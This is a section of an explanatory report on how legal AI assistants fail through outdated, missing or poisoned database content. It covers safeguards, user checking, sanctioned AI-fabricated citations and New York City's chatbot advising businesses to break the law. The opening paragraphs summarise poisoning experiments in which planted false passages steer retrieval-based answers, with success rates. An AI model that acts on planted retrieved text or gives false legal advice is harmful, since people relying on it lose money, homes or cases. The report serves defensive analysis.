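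Systems that search the open web are the most exposed, because anyone can publish a page. Several attackers may also target the same question. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested seven attack methods on general-knowledge questions. The strongest succeeded 87% of the time when used alone and 58% when it competed with others. The second strongest method's success rate fell from 84% to 12%.

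Competition between attackers does little to protect the user, though, because when one attacker fails, the answer may repeat a rival's falsehood. An obscure point of law may also attract only one attacker, in which case the higher rates apply. A product that combines a curated database with web search, as LawCompass does, is exposed to the web's risks whenever an answer uses a web page.

### From small tests to large databases

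The main building-regulation tests used only two documents, split into 850 passages. A commercial legal database is much larger, so false passages may have to compete with many more genuine ones. The thesis cites an experiment in which poisoning worked less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. Of its own tests, the thesis repeated only the forged amendments on a larger collection, of 70 documents, and they again succeeded every time.

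A large database probably protects against false texts better on some questions than on others. It may hold hundreds of passages on a common question about unfair dismissal, but only one or two on a local planning rule. Filtering by place and date leaves even fewer. On a narrow question, a false text might therefore compete with no more passages in a large database than in a small one.

The success rates can't be applied directly to Westlaw or Lexis, because the experiments assume that the attacker has already added the false text, which is the hardest step in attacking a closed database. The rates are more informative for a firm's document store, although a different retriever or model could change them a great deal.

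Both poisoning studies were laboratory experiments, and neither documents an attack on a legal assistant in use. Such an attack could also be hard to recognise, because a firm that found an invented case in an old memo might not know whether someone had planted it or a colleague had copied it from a chatbot.

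## Which technical safeguards catch database errors?

A safeguard finds an error by comparing two things, such as an answer with its source, or a stored statute with the official gazette. If both contain the same mistake, the comparison misses it. A safeguard therefore needs, above all, to draw on information that the error has not affected.

Two examples from earlier sections can serve as tests. In the first, a Vietnamese website answered a question about teachers' summer holidays in June 2024 by quoting a repealed provision, Article 111 of the 2012 Labor Code, more than three years after a new code had replaced it. The second is a hypothetical database with a missing case. It contains *Casey* and *Reynolds*, which describe the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, but not *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that ended that test.

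### Better records

A database can flag a repealed law only if it records which law each text belongs to, when that version of the law applied and what ended it. Bui and Tran Minh organised their Vietnamese collection around such records.

Each law has one stable identifier, shared by all its copies in the collection, including translations and consolidated versions. The software also orders versions of the same law by effective date.

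The software links old laws to the acts that ended them by looking for sentences in which one law declares that it replaces another or that the other has expired. It keeps a repeal only if it is consistent with the rank of the laws and the website's labels. It kept 30,618 complete repeals and rejected 1,061. However, this check could reject a true repeal if the website wrongly labels the old law as still in force.

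Every link also lists the record it came from, the method that produced it and whether it has passed validation. Of nearly 16 million links, 302,211 are awaiting review and 9,793 are flagged. An editor who discovers that one rule misreads dates can use this provenance to find the other links that rule produced.

These records expose the error in the teachers' answer. The answer cites only the "Labor Code", and its publication date points to the 2019 version. But the software also measures how many of a provision's five-word sequences appear in the answer. The answer contains 13% of the sequences in the current Article 111 and all of those in the 2012 version, so the software attributes the quotation to the repealed code. It found 116 answers that quote the 2012 code although their dates pointed to the 2019 one.

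The comparison works only for answers that quote the law, and answers included at least half the text of just 28% of the provisions they cited. When an answer paraphrases the law, the software has to rely mainly on names and dates.

Internal checks can also miss large gaps. The finished database passed all its own checks, with no duplicate identifiers, no links to nonexistent entries and no links without a source. Yet its copy of the 2012 Labor Code lacked the two runs of articles mentioned earlier. Counting the articles would have revealed this, because article numbers run consecutively and the stored text jumps from 117 to 133 and from 193 to 235.

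Citations in other decisions can reveal a missing court decision, which leaves no such gap in the numbering. A developer could list every citation that matches no stored document and look up the most frequent ones. This would probably show that *Dobbs* was missing if the database held later decisions on abortion. To find a missing unpublished ruling that nobody cites, the developer needs an outside list, such as the court's own docket.

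### Why similar wording does not make a text valid

Many assistants search by similarity even when their databases hold good records, but de Martim argues that no similarity search, however accurate, can show whether a legal text is valid.

A provision is in force on a given day only if an official act brought it into force and no later act ended or suspended it. A repeal does not change the provision's wording. Article 111 of the 2012 code, for example, reads the same as it did before its repeal, so its embedding is also the same. A search that compares only wording therefore cannot detect the repeal, even with a better embedding model.

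A similarity score also doesn't show which of two passages a reader needs in order to understand the other, because the score is the same in both directions. Legal dependence often runs only one way. For example, a sub-item may have no meaning without the opening words of its article, but those words don't depend on any particular sub-item.

One could reply that developers can attach dates and labels to each passage. That is true, but then the labels establish validity, and someone has to keep them accurate. de Martim's own proposal relies on such records, and sets four requirements for them:

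1. The database stores legal units, such as articles and their dated versions, and attaches the text to them. A search for all the items in an article can then return the complete list instead of the few closest passages.
2. Each official act that changes the law has its own entry, with its date, the authority behind it and links to the versions before and after. This includes court decisions that change how a provision applies without changing its text.
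3. The database keeps separate dates for when a rule has legal effect and when the official record includes it. These differ if, for example, a law applies retroactively.
4. The assistant uses a fixed set of operations, such as finding the version in force on a given date. A model that writes its own database queries may forget to exclude repealed versions, and the query will still run.

Under the proposal, language models can interpret the question and write the answer, but they should not decide which version of the law was in force.

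de Martim has not tested whether a system that meets these requirements gives better answers. Two of de Martim's earlier papers show that developers can build all four into one system, but no widely documented system yet satisfies the framework in full. The paper suggests tests for future work, such as asking a system to list every act that produced the current version of a provision. The case for the requirements therefore rests on the argument, along with indirect support from experiments on dated versions.

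The records also take a lot of work to maintain, since legal experts have to check how each document fits the structure and keep up with new amendments and rulings. Experts sometimes have to judge whether a law has changed, because a later law can override an earlier one without mentioning it. De Martim recommends that the system flag such conflicts for human review unless a competent authority has already recognised the change.

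If the database recorded the replacement of the 2012 code, such a system would reject the old Article 111 for a question about 2024. But if *Dobbs* were missing, it would present the undue burden test with an orderly history of the decisions behind it, which could make the wrong answer more convincing. De Martim acknowledges that the system's guarantees hold only if its records are correct.

### Ranking texts by date

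A date filter, which accompanied large gains in the German test described earlier, can remove the right text if a recorded date is wrong. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, tested a more forgiving method. Their system retrieves texts with an ordinary search and then reorders them by a combined score:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × timing

The timing score is highest when the date in the question falls within the period when a clause was in force, and it drops as the date moves further outside that period. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the question contains a precise date. If a document gives no usable dates, the system uses the date the document entered the database.

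The researchers tested the method on 12,000 questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. The table shows a ranking score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the right documents appear nearer the top of the first five results.

| Method | With keyword search | With embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates ignored | 0.209 | 0.178 |
| Strict date filter | 0.168 | 0.139 |
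| TimelyRAG | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Strict filter using the correct dates from the answer key | 0.332 | 0.277 |

The strict filter did worse than ignoring dates, but it did best when given the correct dates. The problem therefore seems to be inaccurate dates, not the strictness of the filter. A wrong date does less harm with reordering, which only lowers a text's rank. A developer with reliable dates should probably still use a filter.

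The gains were smaller for law than these averages suggest. The share of legal questions with at least one right document in the first ten results rose from 30.2% to 33.4% with the best of four retrievers, and from 28.0% to 28.3% with the weakest. About two-thirds of the questions still had none. The results might differ for real statutes, because a language model wrote the questions and the successive versions of each rule.

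Nam and colleagues note that their method can't recover a text that the first search missed. The formula can also hide the fact that a version is missing. It scores each candidate's timing relative to the others, so the best one gets a perfect timing score even if it was not in force on the date in question. For a question about 2024, the method should rank the 2019 Labor Code above the 2012 code if the database contains both, but if it contains only the 2012 code, the repealed Article 111 could get a perfect timing score. To prevent this, a developer could add a separate rule that reports when no candidate was in force.

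### Checking an answer against its sources

Another kind of safeguard compares each claim in the finished answer with the retrieved texts. This can catch invented quotations, irrelevant citations and claims that contradict their source.

It can also show which sources an answer really uses. One answer in the Vietnamese collection, about how much notice an employee must give before resigning, cites seven sources. Bui and Tran Minh found that the answer quotes only one, a single point in Article 35 of the Labor Code. Five others are links to related articles, and the last is a decree cited as a whole. A reader who wants to verify the answer should start with Article 35.

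But this kind of check can't catch an answer that faithfully repeats bad law. Bui and Tran Minh's software caught the error in the teachers' answer only because it also had the 2019 code. An answer that applied the undue burden test would pass a comparison with *Reynolds*, whether or not the database contained *Dobbs*.

### Checking whether a source is still in force

The simplest way to find an outdated citation is to look it up in a record of repeals and replacements. In the internet standards experiment mentioned earlier, Shah and colleagues examined what a language model adds to such a lookup. They chose these standards because the publisher records exactly which one replaced which.

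For each of 48 replacements, they prepared four answers:

- a wrong answer that cites the replaced standard;
- a correct answer that cites its successor;
- a correct answer that cites the replaced standard, but for a date before the replacement;
- a correct answer that cites another old standard, which a newer one has amended but not replaced.

The three correct answers are controls to detect a model that rejects old documents in general. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that cited an old standard for a date when it was still current. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

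In the main test, four models received the titles, dates and summaries of both the older and the newer standard. A catch counted only if the model gave as its reason that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. The table shows how many of the 48 outdated citations each model caught, and how many of the 48 amended standards it wrongly called outdated.

| Model | Caught, no record | False alarms, no record | Caught, correct record | False alarms, correct record |
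|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 6 | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 9 | 48 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 6 | 47 | 0 |

The correct record helped every model, but a simple lookup in that record would have caught all 48 with no false alarms. A language model is therefore unnecessary for this task if the record is complete.

Amendment records are seldom complete, however, and as described earlier, the models tended to trust the record even where entries were missing. Shah and colleagues also let the models report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 replacements that the researchers had removed from the record, but no other model did so for more than 3.

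The results suggest that developers should keep the two checks separate. A program would look up each citation, a model would compare the texts without seeing the record, and a person would review any citation that either flagged. The lookup would have caught the 24 replacements still on record, and GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the other 24 from the texts alone. Together they would have caught 47, compared with the 33 that GPT-5.5 caught when it worked from the incomplete record. Claude's total would have risen from 33 to 41. The reviewer would also have to deal with the false alarms in the table's "no record" column. Shah and colleagues did not test this arrangement as a working system.

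Legal texts may be harder to compare than standards. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the new standard had nearly the same title as the old one, and Claude caught 30 of these from the texts alone. When the titles differed, it caught only 7 of 15. The two Vietnamese Labor Codes share a title, but *Casey* and *Dobbs* do not. The test also covered only whole-document replacements, whereas legislatures often amend a single clause.

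A lookup would work for the teachers' answer once someone had established which Labor Code the answer meant. Both checks would fail on the missing case if they relied on the assistant's own database, because the record would not list the overruling and the model would have no later decision to read. An outside citator could show that *Casey* is no longer good law, but the assistant would have to look up *Casey* even when its answer cited only *Reynolds*.

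### A smaller, reviewed collection

Developers can also avoid some errors by limiting what an assistant searches. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a research tool they built with the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, which represents criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer.

The office had first considered a system that writes answers. Experienced defenders gave NotebookLM, a RAG tool from Google, a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions. The team found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations and failures to address legal nuances.

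The team also considered searching all state and federal case law, but worried that the search would return overturned decisions. It cited research showing that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. That figure is only a rough indication of the risk, because it leaves out decisions that are upheld on appeal but lose their authority in a later case. Commercial systems track such changes, but the team considered automatic detection an unsolved problem.

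They chose documents that the defenders already used and trusted. The collection contains 2,896 of the office's appellate briefs from the past 25 years, 168 other internal documents and 351 public directives. Some of these contain warnings about overturned cases or current advice on common issues. The tool returns passages from the collection, with details such as the title and filing date.

A language model writes only short summaries, which help defenders decide which briefs to open. The summaries stay hidden until a user expands them, and they carry a prominent warning that they may be wrong. The tool also blocks copying to keep users from pasting summaries into court filings.

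This design removes one source of error almost entirely, because the model doesn't write the legal argument. It is less clear how well the design protects against outdated law. A brief from 2005, like an old decision, may rely on a case that a court has since overturned. The office's warning helps only if the search returns it along with the brief, and the tool shows only five passages by default. Attaching each warning to every passage that cites the overturned case would be safer. Of the passages that defenders assessed, they judged 66% relevant, but these ratings don't show whether the law in the passages was still valid.

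The smaller collection also limits which questions the tool can answer. One defender asked whether any published New Jersey opinion had addressed *Counterman v. Colorado*, a US Supreme Court decision. To answer reliably, the tool would need an index of all the state's opinions. Another asked whether *State v. Pena-Flores* was still good law. The tool can show this only if a stored document discusses the question. In both cases, a defender who found nothing could not conclude that no authority existed.

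This is probably a good compromise for the office, because its lawyers use the briefs as starting points and can check the cases elsewhere. The same design would protect a member of the public less, because it relies on the reader to notice gaps and outdated cases. Both test cases also remain a problem. A brief that quoted a repealed provision would still look authoritative, and a missing decision would stay hidden unless someone at the office had written a warning about it.

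### Comparison of the safeguards

The table leaves out abstention and the defences against poisoning, which earlier sections covered. Of the safeguards listed, only comparing the database with an outside list can reliably show that a decision such as *Dobbs* is missing.

| Safeguard | Detects | Misses | Independent source it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated versions and repeal links | Provisions that were not in force on the relevant date | Unrecorded and implicit repeals; missing decisions | Official gazette and court rulings |
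| Provenance for each record | The origin of a wrong entry, and other entries produced in the same way | Errors already present in the original source | The official text, for comparison |
| Ranking by date | Old versions that compete with the right one | Versions that are missing or that the first search did not find | Verified dates of legal effect |
| Checking claims against retrieved text | Invented quotations, unsupported claims and misread sources | Faithful repetition of repealed or overruled law | None for this check; a current legal source to catch bad law |
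| Looking up each cited source | Citations to laws or cases listed as replaced or overruled | Gaps in the list; an overruled rule taken from a valid case | A complete amendment record or a citator |
| Comparing old and new texts with a second model | Some replacements that the record omits | Replacements that look different; any change whose newer text is missing | The newer text, from outside the database if necessary |
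| Searching only a reviewed collection | Outdated cases that reviewers have noticed and marked | Law outside the collection; old documents that nobody has reviewed again | Lawyers who follow new decisions and update the warnings |
| Comparing the database with an outside list | Missing articles, statutes and decisions | False or outdated text stored under the right name | Official numbering, gazette indexes and court dockets |

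## Can users tell when the database has failed them?

Errors that get past the technical safeguards reach the user, who sees an answer and a list of sources but not the database behind them.

Most legal assistants link to their sources so that readers can check them. A working link shows only that the database holds a document under that name. The document itself can be fake, like the *Varghese* opinion that Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried. Readers still have to check whether the document supports the claim and is still valid, and whether the answer leaves out anything important.

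| Question | What a lawyer can do | What a member of the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a research service or the court's own records | Look it up in a free archive or on a government website |
| Does it support the claim? | Read it | Read it, but perhaps mistake a dissent or one side's argument for the ruling |
| Is it still valid? | Use a citator and check for amendments | Read the current statute, if it is free; most citators need a paid subscription |
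| Is anything missing? | Search with another tool, read a commentary or ask a specialist | Ask a lawyer or an advice service |

Some outdated answers are easy for anyone to catch. The German tenant whose landlord rejected an emailed objection could open section 574b on the government's free website and see that an email is enough. But the motorist who gave blood in March 2017 could not check the law in force then on that website, because it shows only the current text.

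Missing law, such as the Alabama statute that Lexis+ AI left out, is the hardest problem for both lawyers and lay readers to notice, because there is no link to check. An experienced lawyer may suspect a gap because they know roughly what an answer in their field should contain, such as an exception or a recent appeal. Lay readers and lawyers working in an unfamiliar field seldom know this.

### What the free tools can check

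Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers free tools for checking AI's legal work. In the nonprofit's November 2026 guide, Hicks explains which mistakes each method can catch. The Citation Lookup tool can show that a cited case exists, but a user has to read the case carefully to see whether it supports the point, and use a citator to see whether a later court has overturned it. Spotting a weak argument requires knowing the client and the case.

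Citation Lookup checks one citation at a time, so if a user pastes in a whole passage, it looks up only the first citation it finds. Developers can use another version to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in CourtListener. A citation with no match may still be real, because CourtListener's collection has gaps.

The project is also building a free citator and testing it on cases that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label. For now, someone without a paid subscription can easily confirm that a case exists but may struggle to find out whether it is still good law. None of these tools searches for a governing case that the answer omits.

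Hicks also reports, based on Damien Charlotin's list, that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Most concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

This count does not measure database errors. It would not include a brief that cited a real but repealed statute or one that omitted the governing case. The list also includes only fabrications that someone noticed and a court wrote about, and it does not show how many filings used AI without trouble. Hicks mentions research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Such errors look like ordinary legal writing, so they are less likely to appear in a court's decision about AI.

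### The State Farm filings

A lawyer may not even know which database a tool searches. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, published in August 2026, quotes court filings from a dispute over a fire-damaged house in Carson, California. The owner, Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, sued the insurer State Farm and others. Her lawyer found that State Farm's motions cited cases, quotations and holdings that did not exist.

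Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's lawyers, then confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases and some wrong case titles and false quotations. She had used Irys, an AI tool for legal work. She wrote that she had believed, mistakenly, that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription, which she thought "performed an internal cite check".

The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*. A Los Angeles judge later ordered an attorney for State Farm to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

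It is unclear whether Irys did anything wrong. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the company's current documentation describes a case search that runs on CourtListener and a separate citation checker. The company also advertises that customers need no Westlaw subscription. Brinsa adds that this does not establish which functions Robinson had or used. The incident shows that a user can be wrong about which collection they are relying on, and therefore unable to judge how current or complete it is. It is not evidence that the collection was faulty, because the false cases may have come from the model's memory without any search.

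Supervisors can make the same mistake. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case over a collapsed house in which a junior lawyer filed an unchecked brief that she had apparently written with AI. The senior lawyer believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. State Farm's lead counsel, Kenneth Katel, said he had not known that anyone had used AI.

Opposing lawyers found the errors in the State Farm case, as they did in the CorMedix case. But someone who uses an assistant to decide whether to pay a fine or leave a flat has no opposing lawyer to check the answer.

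### Experiments with law students

Controlled trials better show how well people work with these tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had 127 law students do six tasks, including a client email, a contract and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a RAG tool from the legal publisher vLex, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). o1-preview is a general model that reasons at length before answering. The trial ran in October and November 2024, so both tools are now old.

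LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that, in the first results, the students produced better work on four of the six tasks with either tool, by 8% to 15% with Vincent and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence that the tools made it more accurate was mixed. Work done with Vincent contained 3 hallucinations in total, compared with 11 for o1-preview. The 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* adds that students using Vincent had about as many hallucinations as students using no AI.

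The tools also made the students faster, with productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks in the published version. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found large gains in speed from GPT-4 but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

This is good news about invented material, at least for trained readers with a legal database, but the trial did not test whether students would notice old or missing law.

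### When the assistant is wrong

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) recorded what users did when an assistant made a mistake. A court can give a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests for these a year from companies collecting debts, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

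The assistant searches the case file, which averages about 55 pages, for evidence on each legal requirement. A model picks out relevant quotations and tables, and a program discards any it can't find in the original file. The model then writes a recommendation from what is left, with links to the highlighted passages.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. The table shows how often the decisions were right on five of the seven requirements.

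| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Across all seven requirements, average accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94%, and the time spent on each requirement fell by 26%. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. These errors were few compared with the mistakes the assistant helped them avoid.

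The ownership records are the closest thing to a test of whether people notice missing information, because the company has to name and prove every sale of the debt. Both groups caught only half of the defects in these records. Six defects are too few to draw a conclusion from, but there was no sign that the assistant helped.

Checking a case file is easier than checking legal research in two ways. The file is complete by definition, since a document the company did not file can't support its claim. The students also didn't have to find the law, because legal experts had written the requirements as of September 2025 into the assistant. If the legislature changed one, the assistant would apply the old rule and still cite the right page of the file. Some judges at the court are already considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that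 dependence on software can slow such changes, and they call this an open problem.

### How lay people judge legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested people in the UK who were not selected for legal training. Participants read answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Lawyers wrote half of the answers each person saw, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other half. In two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

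| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Author named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Author hidden, repeated with new participants | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

In both experiments, people slightly preferred the machine's advice when they did not know who had written it. When they knew the author, they showed no statistically significant preference. Telling people that a machine had written the advice did not lower its rating, which suggests that a label such as "generated by AI" is a weak warning.

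In a third experiment, 110 other participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance. But a reader can recognise a machine's style without noticing its errors. One question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and described an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 covers breaches of traffic orders. A reader who knows neither law has little reason to prefer the lawyer's answer.

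The study is limited because participants rated imaginary situations and made no real decisions. The answers also had no links to open, and the researchers did not ask anyone to look for mistakes. A retrieval-based assistant with visible sources might make lay readers more careful, or it might make them even more confident.

### New York City's chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched such an assistant, the MyCity chatbot, to help business owners understand local rules. The bot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and, according to the city's announcement, drew on more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages.

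Reporters tested the bot in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires them to accept it. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The published accounts do not establish whether the web pages, the search or the model was at fault. A shop owner couldn't have known either, and had good reason to trust the answer because it came from the city.

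The city responded with warnings. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the revised page, which told users to "always double-check its information using the provided links" and not to treat the answers as legal advice. This was a lot to ask of people who used the bot because they didn't know the rules. If the linked page left out the cash law, checking it would not have helped them.

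The city also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. The bot was a small part of the MyCity programme, which had cost $100 million by the time the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* judged the programme poorly managed.

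A city law now requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess the risks of such tools and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

### Who answers for a wrong answer?

Lawyers answer to the court and the client for what they file, whichever tool they used. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises that a competent lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do. It also says that managers have to set clear policies on AI use and supervisors have to make sure staff follow them. The opinion is only guidance, and each state enforces its own rules.

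One court ruling, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, bars any citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Relying on a well-known brand is no excuse, according to an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block reported by PYMNTS. Katel accepted full responsibility for the State Farm filings although, by his account, he did not know how his colleague had prepared them.

These duties are clearest for invented cases, which a lawyer can always discover by looking them up, and harder to apply to gaps in a database. Magesh and colleagues call the duty to supervise and verify AI a central open question. The vendor knows what its collection contains and how quickly it is updated, while the lawyer usually has only the vendor's description. Yet vendors tell customers to check every result, as Thomson Reuters did when it launched its research assistant, which leaves most of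 the responsibility with the customer.

A member of the public who follows bad advice may have nobody to hold responsible, though a disclaimer does not always protect the provider. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the New York commissioner whose department worked on the MyCity bot, was referring to that case when he said "That can't happen to government".

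Suing a government over wrong advice can be harder than suing an airline. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder with a disability pension asked how much he could earn without losing it. Navy staff gave him a limit that Congress had already changed, and he lost six months of payments by relying on it. The US Supreme Court ruled that wrong official advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. That ruling concerns federal payments, and other claims may turn out differently. But an official assistant with an outdated database could put many people in the same position.

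### Does checking use up the time saved?

If a lawyer has to read every cited source, run each one through a citator and search for anything missing, the assistant may save little time. Searching for missing law takes the longest, because it largely repeats the research the assistant was meant to do.

The Los Angeles experiment partly answers this objection. The students were faster even though their time included checking the recommendations, because confirming a highlighted date takes less time than finding it in 55 pages. Software can also do some of the routine work. In a test reported in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, GPT-5 with search tools caught every nonexistent citation and 84% of the cases that a brief had misrepresented.

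Another reply, which Formal Opinion 512 supports, is that the amount of checking should depend on the stakes. In its example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate, they don't necessarily have to read every contract.

If a check takes c minutes and reveals an error in a share p of answers, finding one error takes c/p minutes on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening the cited sources takes 10 minutes and reveals an error in 5% of answers. Finding one error then takes 200 minutes, which is well worthwhile for a court filing but perhaps not for background notes that a colleague will research again. If an independent search for missing law takes an hour and finds a gap in 2% of answers, finding one gap takes 50 hours. This may still be worthwhile when a missed exception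 could lose the case.

The method depends on knowing p, and vendors seldom publish the figures needed to estimate it. A firm could estimate p itself by fully checking a random sample of the answers it receives, including a new search for missing law. It would have to do this separately for each field of law, because a tool that covers federal tax well may have large gaps in local housing rules.

People without a lawyer can't check for errors or gaps in the database themselves. A tenant facing eviction asks one question and may have no citator, no sample of the system's past answers and no training in legal research. The answer needs a thorough check because the tenant could lose their home, but they would need a lawyer or an advice service to do it.
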